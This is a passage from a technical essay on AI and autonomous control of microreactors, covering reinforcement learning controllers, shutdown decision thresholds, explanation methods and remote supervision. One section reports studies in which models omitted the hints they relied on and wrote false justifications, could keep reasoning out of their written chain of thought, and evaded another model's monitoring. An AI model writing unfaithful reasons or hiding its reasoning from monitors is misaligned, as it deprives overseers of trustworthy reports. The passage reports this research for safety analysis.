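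Simulating one manoeuvre in detail took days, so the agent learned on a fast approximation, using 21,600 randomly generated demand curves. In 30 test runs on the same approximation, it broke a limit 0.15% of the time, by very small amounts. Fixed weights led to more violations, 0.33% of the time with the best weight tried (0.4) and 37% with a weight of 0.1. In one illustrated run, a reference governor let a temperature fall slightly below its limit, while the agent kept it within the limit.

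A violation rate of 0.15% would still mean 13 hours a year if the plant followed load continuously. The rate is also a different quantity from the one in the original constraint. It averages about 3.4 steps per run of 2,250, which could mean a few steps in every run or a hundred in one. Sun and colleagues place their method at the level where training encourages an agent to satisfy constraints but does not guarantee that it will.

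They then connected a version of the agent to the detailed simulation and capped how fast its power target could change. The agent followed demand well until one temperature approached its limit. Then the agent's commands began to oscillate and destabilised other parts of the plant. The researchers suspect that the fast approximation, which they had fitted to smooth power changes, misrepresented how sharply power responds to abrupt ones. Their conclusion that the test suggests "efficacy in real-world scenarios" is too generous, because the agent failed when a temperature neared its limit. The same agent might do better behind a governor or filter based on a more accurate model, but the researchers did not test this.

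### NAMAC

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) combines diagnosis, forecasting, choice and checking in one sequence. A group led from North Carolina State University developed it for Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho that closed in 1994, and tested it on a simulator. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes a first version that advises operators, and mentions replacing conventional control guidelines as an option for remote microreactors.

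The test problem is a failing coolant pump. The reactor has two primary pumps, and if one slows down, the other can speed up to compensate. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, describe a second version, which works as follows:

1. A neural network estimates the peak fuel temperature, which no sensor measures, from sodium temperatures at three places.
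2. A strategy inventory lists the available responses, each with a final torque for the healthy pump and a time to start raising it. In the demonstration, 245 of 300 candidates were available.
3. A second network forecasts fuel temperature and power for each response until the end of a 250-second run.
4. A scoring rule ranks the forecasts. Fuel temperature, power and pump torque each earn 5 points per second in the best range and 1 in an acceptable range, and lose 10 outside both. Fuel above 685 °C is in the worst range.
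5. If the operator accepts the top-ranked response, the simulator carries it out.
6. A discrepancy checker later compares the forecast with what happened. If the typical error in power or fuel temperature exceeds 10% of the initial value, it orders a shutdown.

In the demonstration, NAMAC recommended raising the healthy pump's torque by about 12%, starting 48 seconds after the recommendation. The discrepancies were below 1% at both checks, so the reactor kept running.

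Following the first version's advice kept the fuel below the 685 °C criterion when one pump lost half its speed over 50 seconds. The fuel reached 698.8 °C if the operator did nothing, but peaked at 655.5 °C if the operator ran the other pump at its maximum, as advised. The forecast peak was 664.1 °C. But when a pump slowed faster than in the training data, the first version often predicted a safe outcome when the actual outcome was unsafe. The second version worked across a much wider range. In 46 pump failures, the discrepancy exceeded 10% only three times, each after a complete and very rapid loss of torque, and in those cases the checker would have shut the reactor down.

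These results show that the sequence works in simulation. They are weaker evidence about the uncertainty in a real plant, because the same simulator produced the training data and stood in for the reactor, and it paused while NAMAC computed. Adding random noise of about half a degree to one sodium temperature increased the typical error of the chosen diagnosis network roughly tenfold, to about 14 °C. NAMAC scores responses using the forecast temperature without an error range, so it would rank them as if that error were zero. With a standard deviation of 14 °C, a chance constraint at 0.1% would require a margin of 43 °C.

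The checker's 10% limit, which Lin and colleagues chose for demonstration, is also too loose. Ten percent of the normal fuel temperature, 606 °C, is about 61 °C, so a forecast of 640 °C could pass the check even if the fuel was actually at 690 °C, above the 685 °C criterion. A limit based on the remaining margin to the criterion would be better. The checker also takes its fuel temperature from the diagnosis network, so an error in that network can hide the problem the checker is meant to reveal. Finally, the checker ran at 100 and 200 seconds, but in the first version's test the fuel reached its peak of 698.8 °C within 54 seconds of the fault when nobody acted.

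### A ladder of fallbacks

NAMAC's checker has only two outcomes, carrying on or shutting down. An unattended reactor also needs intermediate responses, because most doubts about an estimate are temporary or concern only part of the plant.

| Response | Suitable when | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The estimate is doubtful, but the reactor is steady and well inside its limits | Temperature feedback and the basic control loops |
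| Reduce power | The error range has widened or the margin is shrinking | The drums and normal heat removal |
| Hand over | The main controller is suspect, but the equipment is healthy | A verified backup, or a remote crew with a working link and enough time |
| Shut down | The other responses cannot keep the limits, or the fault may affect the drums, cooling or several sensors | Shutdown equipment and a path for decay heat |

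Holding can mean keeping the power constant or keeping the control drums still. If the power sensor may be wrong, a loop that holds power constant could follow a false reading, so it is safer to freeze the drums and let temperature feedback steady the core. This works for minutes, but over hours, changes in xenon shift the temperature and the drums have to move again.

The chance constraint determines how far to reduce power. In the opening example, when the standard deviation grows to 15 °C, power must fall from 80% to 74%. The simpler levels of automation that Ramuhalli and Cetiner describe already include automatic power reductions, which engineers call run-backs.

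Handing over to people requires a deadline. If a remote crew doesn't confirm within, say, five minutes, the controller should switch to the backup or reduce power. It can skip steps when a fault develops quickly. It should return to normal operation only after the doubt has stayed resolved for some time, to avoid switching back and forth.

### When to shut down

Ramuhalli and Cetiner use the conventional definition of risk, probability times consequence, which leads directly to a threshold. Let p be the probability that a dangerous fault is present. Suppose an unneeded shutdown costs 1 unit, running on with a fault costs 200, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Running on then has an expected cost of 200p, and shutting down costs 1 − p. Shutting down is cheaper when

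$$200p>1-p\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1}{201}\approx0.5\%$$

The controller should therefore shut down even when it is more than 99% likely that nothing is wrong. If the community has no other source of heat in winter and an unneeded shutdown causes 10 units of harm, the threshold rises to 10/210, or 4.8%.

Suppose the reactor can also run at half power, which costs 0.1 units and reduces the cost of a fault from 200 to 40. The expected cost of this option is 0.1 + 40p, which is the lowest of the available choices when p is between 0.06% and 2.2%. The reactor should carry on below that range and shut down above it. Adding the half-power option therefore raises the shutdown threshold more than fourfold.

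The threshold also shows how much an alarm should count. The detector in the earlier example raises 72 false alarms a day while watching for a fault that occurs once a month. After one alarm, the probability of a fault is about 0.04%, far below the 0.5% threshold. A second alarm from independent evidence raises it to about 0.8%, which would justify a shutdown if the half-power option didn't exist. The second alarm should come from a different instrument, because two alarms in a row from the same noisy sensor are not independent.

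The calculation assumes that the controller has to decide now. If another minute of readings would show whether there is a fault, the relevant harm is what a fault could do in that minute, which is often small in a core that changes slowly. A fast-growing fault leaves no time to wait. The fault probability must also be accurate at very low values. If the software gives a probability of 0.5% on 2,000 occasions, about ten should turn out to be faults, but no single reactor will supply that many cases. The protection system's fixed limits should therefore not depend on the calculation. The figure of 200 should include only the harm that could still happen with that system in place, mostly damaged equipment and a long outage.

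### After an unneeded shutdown

A restart at an unattended site may have to wait for a flight, or at least for someone offsite to review the records. If a controller shuts the reactor down needlessly once a month and each outage lasts three days, the reactor loses 36 days a year, or about 10% of its output. Ramuhalli and Cetiner expect that microreactors will need to run at high output for most of the year to compete with diesel generators at remote sites.

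When the reactor stops, a village or a base may lose heating, water pumps and communications, so the site needs diesel or batteries that start without help. The reactor's own instruments and its link to the remote centre may run on the same supply. Each stop and restart also wears the metal by cooling and heating it. Respondents in Agarwal's survey expected start-up and shutdown to need more human action than steady running, so a needless shutdown adds a difficult manoeuvre.

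The fission products in the fuel also keep releasing decay heat after shutdown. After a long run, this heat equals about 47 seconds of full-power output over the first hour and almost nine minutes over the first day. In a 1-megawatt reactor with 5 tonnes of graphite and metal, each kilogram storing about 1 kilojoule per degree, it would warm the core by about 9 °C in the first hour and 100 °C in the first day if no heat escaped. Passive heat loss should keep the rise well below this, unless the fault that caused the shutdown has also blocked the heat's path to the outside. The temperature sensors and the communication link therefore need enough battery power to keep working until the power supply returns or a crew arrives.

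## Explaining the controller's actions

A controller that reduces power whenever its estimate becomes doubtful will sometimes do so when nothing is wrong with the reactor, and somebody will want to know why. Take the reactor from the earlier example, running at 80% power with its hottest fuel at an estimated 715 °C and a limit of 750 °C. Two thermocouples, A and B, measure the coolant at the same point as it leaves the core, and both normally read 640 °C. One night B climbs to 665 °C while A stays where it was. The software can't tell which sensor is right. It leaves the fuel estimate at 715 °C and treats half the gap between the sensors, d, as an extra source of error:

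$$\sigma^2=8^2+\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2$$

With a gap of 25 °C, the standard deviation rises from 8 to about 15 °C. At an accepted risk of 1 in 1,000, the controller can then allow only 74% power, rounded down to a whole percent. It turns the drums inwards, and the site loses 6 percentage points of output.

An overseer in the remote centre has a few minutes to decide whether to accept the reduction, order a shutdown or send a technician. They first need to know that two sensors disagree and that a rise in temperature has not been confirmed. They also need to know why the controller rejected the alternatives. Staying at 80% would have carried a 0.9% risk of crossing the limit, nine times what the owner accepts, and a shutdown would have cut off the site when reducing to 74% was enough. Finally, they need to know how confident the software is in its decision (here it has no basis for preferring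 either sensor) and what would reverse it (a gap of 16 °C or less between the readings).

An engineer who investigates a week later has more time, and must reproduce the decision from the saved inputs and the same version of the software, find out which sensor was wrong and judge whether 16 °C was a sensible threshold. An inspector who reviews the design before the reactor runs must learn how the controller would respond to any disagreement between the sensors, and also to the awkward case in which both drift together and never disagree.

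An explanation of the controller's action needs to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually determined the action. If the controller reduced power without establishing which sensor was wrong, "Sensor B has failed" is an unfaithful explanation, even though it may well be true.

### A rule that people can read

If a finite state machine makes the decision, the rule it applied is the explanation. For example, a rule might move the reactor from power operation to reduced power when the two outlet sensors differ by more than 16 °C for five seconds. The log records the mode, the two readings and the rule. This explanation can differ from the real reason only if the text on the screen comes from somewhere other than the running program, such as an outdated manual.

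The rule omits the derivation of its 16 °C threshold. At 80% power the fuel is 35 °C below its limit, so the standard deviation can be at most 35/3.09 = 11.3 °C, and the formula above reaches that value at a gap of 16 °C. At 70% power the fuel is 20 °C cooler, and the same calculation gives a maximum gap of 32 °C. A fixed threshold is therefore wrong at most power levels. Putting the formula in the rule would make it right at all of them, but only an engineer could then read it. The overseer can use the short rule as long as the inspector has the derivation.

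### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different action. In this event, power would have stayed at 80% if B had read 656 °C or less. An engineer can find that threshold by running a copy of the controller with altered readings, without knowing how the controller works, even if it is a neural network. The copy keeps 80% power with B at 640 °C and reduces it with B at 665 °C, so the threshold lies between them. The engineer then tests the midpoint and keeps halving the interval that contains the threshold, which locates it to within a degree after five runs.

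One decision has many counterfactuals. Power would also have stayed at 80% if A had read 649 °C, or if the fuel estimate had been 11 degrees lower. A technician can check a sensor but can't act on the statement about the fuel. It is also unclear whether the fuel could have been at 704 °C at that power, because this would require colder coolant or a higher flow, and either would have changed other readings. Jadhav, Sevak and Bui (2026) point out in *XRL-LLM*, which deals with power grids, that standard methods alter inputs without checking whether the result is physically possible. At a reactor, engineers could make the change in the digital twin, for instance by lowering the temperature of the incoming coolant, and let the twin calculate the other readings.

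### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The most common method uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. For input i in a set N of n inputs, the share is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here v(S) is the controller's output when the inputs in group S have their actual values and the others have reference values, such as averages over normal operation. In effect, the calculation switches the inputs from reference to actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes when input i switches, and averages this change over every order. The shares add up to the difference between the actual and reference outputs.

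Suppose a neural network has learned to make the same reduction based on the readings of sensors A and B. The table shows how the 6 points divide between the sensors for three choices of reference value.

| Reference for both sensors | Reduction if only A takes its actual value | Reduction if only B does | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 °C | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 652.5 °C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
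| 665 °C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Every row explains the same decision. When the reference is the present normal reading, all the credit goes to B. When the reference is 665 °C, which could come from records of running at higher power, all the credit goes to A, and an overseer might send a technician to replace a healthy sensor. The gap actually caused the decision, but it is not one of the network's inputs. Designers can avoid the problem by calculating the gap first and giving it to the network in place of one of the readings.

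An even split can mislead as well. Suppose the coolant flow had also dropped slightly, and the network took off another 4 points for that. With the middle reference value, flow gets 4 points of credit and each thermocouple gets 3. A chart of the credits therefore puts flow first, although the disagreement between the thermocouples accounts for 6 of the 10 points. Treating the two thermocouples as a single player corrects the order, but someone has to know beforehand which sensors are redundant.

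Some versions of the method fill in each missing input with a value that is likely given the known ones, so they can credit a sensor that the network doesn't use. If the network uses only sensor A, and sensor B normally agrees with A, then knowing B is as good as knowing A, and each gets half the credit. Other versions fill in missing inputs independently of the known ones. They avoid this error but run the network on combinations of readings that the plant could never produce, where its output may be meaningless.

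The exact calculation needs the output for every possible group of inputs. The controller that Jadhav and colleagues studied has 37 inputs, which makes about 137 billion groups, so they used an approximation called KernelSHAP.

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed air, applies Shapley values at three levels, which would suit different readers at a reactor. A chart for one decision would help the overseer and the engineer. A plot of an input's Shapley value against the input itself would let an inspector check that the response makes physical sense, for example that a wider gap between sensors never leads to more power. Averages over many decisions show which inputs usually matter, but would hide an event as rare as this one.

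Attributions can also help people judge a diagnosis. Reddy and colleagues combined them with measures of uncertainty, and *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* adds a second model that uses the attributions to assess whether the first model's diagnosis of a nuclear plant is trustworthy. A diagnosis of thermocouple drift based mainly on turbine speed, for example, would be suspect. But the second model is also trained on examples, and a fault missing from the first model's examples is probably missing from the second's too.

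### Copying a neural network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, with an action at the end of each path. Engineers can fit one to a trained network and read the tree instead. *ReShap* (2026) describes a procedure in which engineers run the network through many simulated episodes, record every state with the action the network chose, and calculate Shapley values for each state. They then fit decision trees and simple regressions to the full record, because a small selection of interesting states could misrepresent how the network usually behaves.

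A decision tree fitted to a neural network's actions can go wrong when it controls the simulator itself, because its small errors lead to states the network never visited. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore collects states from runs under both the tree and the network, records what the network would have done in each state, and fits the tree again. A language model then describes the behaviour in words.

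The tree can miss important parts of the network's behavior. If a million seconds of training data contain 200 seconds of sensor disagreement, a tree that ignores disagreement still matches the network 99.98% of the time. The engineer therefore has to measure the match separately in rare conditions and add more of those conditions to the data. An ordinary tree also tests only one input at a time ("is B above 650 °C?"), so it needs a long series of tests to approximate the gap between A and B, unless the gap is itself an input. If the largest gap in the data was 25 °C, the tree gives 74% power for every larger gap too, although the chance constraint would allow only 64% at 40 °C.

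The tree may also choose the same actions as the network but base them on different inputs. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) found that a tree copied from a neural controller can rely on different inputs while performing as well as the original or better. Such a tree may be a good replacement for the network, but it is less reliable as an explanation of a network that remains in use. An older paper, *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021), trains the tree to maximize reward instead of matching the network's actions, which is suitable only if the tree will replace the network.

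Researchers have also trained controllers that are readable from the start. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) describes an algorithm that searched for a short formula to set the temperature target of a simulated chemical reactor. With T for the measured temperature, S for the desired one and t counting time steps, the formula it found can be rearranged as

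$$\hat T_t=S+(S-T_t)-(T_t-T_{t-30})-1$$

The target is the desired temperature, plus the present error, minus the change over the last 30 steps, minus one degree. The error and the change act like the proportional and derivative terms in a PID loop, so the search ended close to what a control engineer would have written by hand. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) proposes another compromise for chemical plants, in which people write the sequence of steps and the learning algorithm chooses only the numbers in each step. For the start-up of a microreactor, this would keep the procedure readable while the algorithm chose, say, how fast to heat the core.

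### Finding the fault behind the action

The overseer wants to know not only why the controller reduced power but also which sensor is wrong, and the software can often use physics to find out. The rise in coolant temperature across the core equals the power divided by the product of the coolant's flow rate and heat capacity. Suppose the coolant enters at 390 °C, and the power and flow readings imply a rise of 250 °C. At the outlet, thermocouple A reads 640 °C, which matches. Thermocouple B reads 665 °C, a rise of 275 °C, which would take 10% more power than the instruments measure. The software can compare these readings with the pattern that each single fault would produce.

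| Fault | A and B agree? | Heat balance using A | Heat balance using B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is wrong | No | Fails | Holds |
| B is wrong | No | Holds | Fails |
| Flow meter is wrong | Yes | Fails | Fails |

A fault in B is the only single fault that fits. The diagnosis includes its reasons, and an overseer can check each one by hand. The software can then ignore B, and the controller can restore most of the lost power. The pattern would be the same if A read 25 °C low and the flow meter read 10% high, but two matching faults are far less likely than one, unless something such as a bad calibration caused both.

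Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, tested this approach on real equipment at Argonne National Laboratory. They connected PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and used a loop that purifies liquid sodium by cooling it until impurities settle out. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly calls the loop a molten salt facility.) The thermocouples sit on the outside of the pipes, and PRO-AID uses conservation laws to calculate some unmeasured quantities.

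During operation, the staff added 10 °C to the reading of one thermocouple at a heat exchanger's outlet. About a minute later, the time PRO-AID needs to distinguish a discrepancy from noise, five of its checks failed. This combination matched a single fault, a false reading from that thermocouple. A separate program supplied GPT-4 with the sensors, the possible faults and the links between them, and GPT-4 put the diagnosis into words. The design's main strength is that PRO-AID uses physics to narrow down the fault before the language model writes anything.

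GPT-4's explanations were less reliable than the diagnosis. When the researchers asked why the system had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4 correctly answered that each would have set off a different combination of checks, but its list of those faults (F1 to F4 and F7 to F9) omitted F5. It also correctly concluded that a nearby thermocouple was working normally, but it described the readings as rising and becoming less consistent, which would suggest a fault. The test covered one fault and produced no error rate.

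Later work has not established how often such systems are wrong. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) reports high accuracy on 60 questions, but even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 5%. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) still describes systematically evaluating language models' diagnoses as an open challenge.

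Some newer assistants give the language model a larger role. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a rig with three coolant loops whose live data go to GPT-4o along with the operator's question. One sample question is whether it is safe to increase reactor power. GPT-4o has to make that judgement itself, whereas GPT-4 at Argonne only had to describe one, so GPT-4o's answer needs a separate check against the plant's limits.

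*Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (Texas A&M University, April 2026) presents AROMA-GPT, an assistant developed by graduate researcher Zavier Ndum Ndum. It connects a language model to a physics-based digital twin, a store of technical knowledge and specialised tools. It advises a person, who makes the decision. Ndum wants the system to be faithful, meaning that it stays close to verified reactor behaviour. That requirement differs from explaining an action faithfully. Without access to the controller's own log, an assistant in the worked event could describe every temperature correctly and still give the wrong reason for the reduction. The university's announcement includes no test results.

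### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The direct test is to change the named cause and see whether the action changes. For the worked event, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Restore the controller and the digital twin to their saved state just before the decision, and confirm that the replay produces the same reduction.
2. Set B to 640 °C and leave everything else alone. Power should stay at 80%.
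3. Put B back to 665 °C and change something that the explanation treats as irrelevant, such as turbine speed. The reduction should still happen.
4. Try gaps of 15 and 17 °C, one on each side of the stated threshold.
5. Repeat the test on many events, and compare the results with those of changing inputs at random.

The last step is needed because a controller may react to almost any change. If a random change alters the action 70% of the time, and changing the cause named in the explanation alters it 80% of the time, the explanation adds little.

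An engineer can change one sensor reading by itself, because real sensors fail one at a time. A physical change such as lower coolant flow also alters other quantities, because the core warms, reactivity falls and power drops. The twin has to calculate these effects, so its errors affect the test. The test is also less specific, because if the controller's action changes, any of the altered quantities could be responsible.

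Jadhav and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simulated electricity network with 33 connection points. A neural network, trained with the same algorithm that Tunkle and colleagues used for control drums, switched two capacitor banks and adjusted two transformers to keep voltages within limits, reducing violations by 90.5%. Shapley values identified the most influential inputs for each action, and a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, turned them into an explanation. The researchers then changed the loads on the network to alter the most influential input, solved the physical equations again and checked whether the controller chose a different action.

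The explanations scored 0.81 for causal faithfulness under critical loading, when several voltages sag below their limit. If that score is the share of cases in which the action changed, about one explanation in five gave as its main cause something that made no difference. The researchers also had a language model grade the explanations in 30 scenarios for qualities such as coherence and fluency. The average was 4.13 out of 5, a third higher than for sentences generated from templates. A false explanation can be coherent and fluent too, so for an unattended reactor the 0.81 is the more important result. (Whether better explanations lead people to better decisions is a separate matter.)

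A true explanation can also fail the test. If a pump's vibration alarm would have capped power at 74% by itself, removing the disagreement between the thermocouples changes nothing, even though that disagreement was enough to cause the reduction. To detect this, the engineer has to remove both causes and then restore them one at a time.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model that chose the action, like the one Lee and colleagues trained to write rod commands, could also write down its reasons. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The chain of thought may leave out how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a log of the decision.

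Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, reviews several experiments on whether AI models explain their answers truthfully. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for them. However, leaving out a hint does not prove that the rest of the reasoning is false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that omitted the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

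Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* repeated an earlier experiment with 11 models from six families and found that unfaithful reasoning occurs mostly on easy tasks. This is probably because a model has to write out the steps of a hard problem to solve it. Deciding to reduce power because two sensors disagree takes a subtraction and a comparison, which a capable model can do without writing anything. A controller's written reasons would then be least dependable for the routine decisions that make up most of its work.

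Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that monitoring models through their written reasoning will become harder as models become more capable. They studied how well OpenAI's models can reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. A model with the first ability can leave its real reasons unwritten, and a model with the second can write something else. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model. Models that had learned to predict text better, and models with certain changes in architecture, reasoned better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the written reasoning. A reactor's owner who replaced one language model with a newer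 one might therefore get better control of the reactor but worse explanations, and would have to repeat the tests of faithfulness with every new version.

Those tests can take the same form as before. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of tests for written reasoning, including intervention tests. An engineer could make the thermocouple readings agree in the twin, then compare the new command and text with the originals. If the controller now keeps power at 80% instead of reducing it, but the original text attributed the reduction to falling demand, that text was unfaithful.

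Having a second language model read the first one's reasons is not a reliable way to check its actions. In a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Exame also describes, one OpenAI model checked records of another model's violations. It missed 19% of them when it had only the actions and 51% when it also had the full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The result is still a good argument for checking a drum command against the reactor's limits before reading the reasons.

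### Readable controllers or verified behaviour

Since a separate explanation can be wrong, some researchers would use only controllers that people can read directly. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* notes growing support for this view in high-stakes fields, at least where readable models perform about as well as opaque ones. That may well be the case on reactors, since the tracking errors of PID and reinforcement learning differed little on short runs.

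Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, cited in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020), argue that people need to understand a system when they have not managed to write down everything they want from it. If the requirements were complete, testing the controller against them would be enough. For example, nothing in Tunkle and colleagues' reward stopped their agent with eight separate drum speeds from turning drums against each other. Someone who read that behaviour as a written rule would have objected at once.

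But the researchers still found the fault by looking at how the drums moved. *Multistep Criticality Search and Power Shaping in Microreactors with Reinforcement Learning* notes that neural policies are not interpretable, but engineers can study their actions. Reading a controller's logic is also weaker evidence of how it will behave than it seems. A PID loop with a gain of 0.78 is as readable as one with 0.078, and it takes analysis or a test to show which one makes the power oscillate. Engineers can read every line of a state machine with thousands of transitions and may still not understand the whole.

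Verification has limits too. It covers only the requirements and conditions that somebody listed, and the results of simulation tests depend on how accurate the simulator is. Readable controllers such as trees and state machines are also much easier to check exhaustively than neural networks.

Readability matters less for some decisions than for others. A controller that sets the drum speed once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day, and nobody will read the reasons for them, so limits and thorough testing matter more for these decisions. Readability matters more for reductions in power, changes of mode and shutdowns, which are rare, require people to respond and are easy to write as rules. The two approaches also work well together. If a neural network sets the power target at 80% and a safety filter cuts it to 74% because the thermocouple readings conflict, the filter's record fully explains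 the reduction, even though nobody can read the network. If the network itself sets the target at 74%, the filter does nothing and nobody can tell why the power was reduced. A designer could prevent this by barring the network from lowering the power target on its own, but the reactor might then keep running at 80% through a fault that the network had detected and no rule covered.

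## Supervising reactors from a distance

A remote centre saves money only if each person in it watches several reactors. At the staffing costs assumed earlier, one round-the-clock post shared by twenty 1-megawatt reactors adds about $6 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. The controllers turn the drums. The person in the post, the overseer, approves power schedules, reads the explanation when a reactor unexpectedly reduces power, decides whether an alarm justifies flying out a technician, and occasionally orders a shutdown.

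### Watching twenty reactors at once

Hughes Green and colleagues divide situation awareness, a person's grasp of what a plant is doing, into perceiving its condition, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Distance can make all three harder, since nobody is there to hear a worn pump bearing. The pump's control loop holds the speed steady by supplying more current, so the speed looks normal on the overseer's screen. The overseer may not notice the problem until the pump stops, unless the designers fitted a vibration sensor or chose to display the current.

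In an existing plant, the control room can radio a colleague to go and look. At an unattended site, the overseer has to rely on a camera, which may not point the right way, or arrange a flight to the site. Anticipating what the plant will do therefore depends more on training and on the overseer's mental picture of it. Software could help by displaying a forecast beside the present readings. *An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a controller that could supply this forecast, because it makes its predictions faster than real time.

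*Operational Challenges in Small Modular Reactors* (Kuula, Heikkilä and Wahlström, 2026) lists central management of several facilities among the main challenges, along with smaller crews and remote staff. Hughes Green and colleagues cite research on remote air traffic control and shipping, where people responsible for several locations at once had significant trouble with workload. Long stretches of low engagement broken by sudden spikes in demand already occur in today's control rooms, and Morrow and Hughes Green think this pattern will be more pronounced in advanced reactors.

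An overseer may also send a command meant for one reactor to another, a mistake that is easy to make when twenty reactors of one design have identical screens. But making each screen different would cause trouble when a new crew takes over a reactor, because even small differences in colours or terms can mislead them about the plant. A sensible compromise is to use the same layout and colours everywhere, mark each site with a large name and a photograph, and make the overseer type the name before a command goes out.

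### What regulators and developers expect of the overseer

The NRC is still preparing guidance on these jobs, and its *Research Information Letters* (2026) include two on the subject. RIL 2026-01, published on 13 April, covers remote operation, both from central facilities and with the work split between on-site and off-site staff. It identifies the main human factors challenges and recommends what guidance should cover. RIL 2026-02, published on 1 May, is a more preliminary look at autonomous operation. It defines the terms, discusses how greater autonomy changes people's work and covers what further guidance reviewers need. A third letter, on dividing functions between people and machines, had no publication date as of late August.

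Idaho National Laboratory's *Human Factors Considerations for Anticipated Uses of Autonomy in Advanced Reactor Technologies* surveys developers' public statements about their plans, which range from high automation to full autonomy. It helps show which designs reviewers may have to deal with, but it does not assess whether existing guidance is adequate, which later reports address.

Morrow and Hughes Green note that some of these plans awkwardly combine a highly autonomous reactor with a person who is supposed to step in when something unforeseen happens. After weeks of having nothing to do, that person needs to know what the automation is doing and what it cannot handle. An overseer whose only control is a shutdown button has a much easier job, but the customer loses power whenever the overseer is in doubt.

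The industry is wary of using artificial intelligence for autonomous control. In a preliminary survey that Agarwal presented in 2025, 13% of respondents were comfortable with AI as part of a nuclear plant's autonomous control system, 64% were not and 23% were unsure. Only 34% thought autonomous control required AI. The question did not distinguish between a neural network that turns control drums and one that only sorts alarms, and opinions on the two could differ a great deal. Respondents ranked the regulatory path and cybersecurity as the biggest of six challenges. Human factors ranked fourth, behind cost. That ranking may be too low, because the savings depend heavily on one person being able to supervise many reactors.

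### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose each of the twenty reactors develops a real fault once in 1,000 days on average. The detector catches 99% of faults, and on a day without a fault it has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. When an alarm sounds, the probability that the fault is real is

$$\frac{0.001\times0.99}{0.001\times0.99+0.999\times0.01}=\frac{0.00099}{0.01098}\approx9\%$$

Over a year the fleet produces about 80 alarms, of which 7 are real and 73 are false. An overseer who dismissed them all would be right ten times out of eleven but would miss every fault. A new overseer who conscientiously checks each alarm has a 39% chance of finding that the first ten are all false.

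Catching 100% of faults instead of 99% raises the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% a day raises that share to about half. Because faults are so rare, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the fault rate before an alarm is as likely to be true as false.

Under the costs assumed earlier for the shutdown decision, a 9% chance of a dangerous fault would justify stopping the reactor unless more evidence could arrive in time. If each shutdown lasted three days, false alarms would then keep each reactor offline for about 11 days a year. A second, independent check is therefore worth paying for. Suppose it confirms 95% of real faults and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms.

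| | Alarms per year | Real faults among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 80 | 7.2 | 9% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 10.5 | 6.9 | 65% |
| Not confirmed | 70 | 0.4 | 0.5% |

About once every three years, an unconfirmed alarm is real, so the display should move these alarms to a lower-priority list and keep checking them against new readings rather than hide them. For each alarm, it should show how often alarms of that kind have been real, which readings set it off and how long the overseer has to decide. The label "Confidence 99%" would be misleading for this detector, because 99% is the share of faults it catches and an overseer would naturally read it as the chance that the alarm is real.

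The average workload is light. If each alarm takes four hours to settle, the year's alarms occupy 320 of 8,760 hours. If alarms were independent, a new one would arrive while another was still open about three times a year. But alarms will often have a common cause, because the reactors share a design and software. A faulty update could set off twenty alarms in a minute. The display should then group them as one event and list the sites.

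The worst hour therefore matters more for staffing than the average one. A second overseer on every shift would cost another $6 per megawatt-hour. A colleague on call at home would cost much less but might take half an hour to start helping. Either way, a reactor must be able to keep itself safe until someone is free. No staffing plan could make up for a poor detector. The one described earlier, which raised 72 false alarms a day at a single reactor, would raise one a minute across this fleet.

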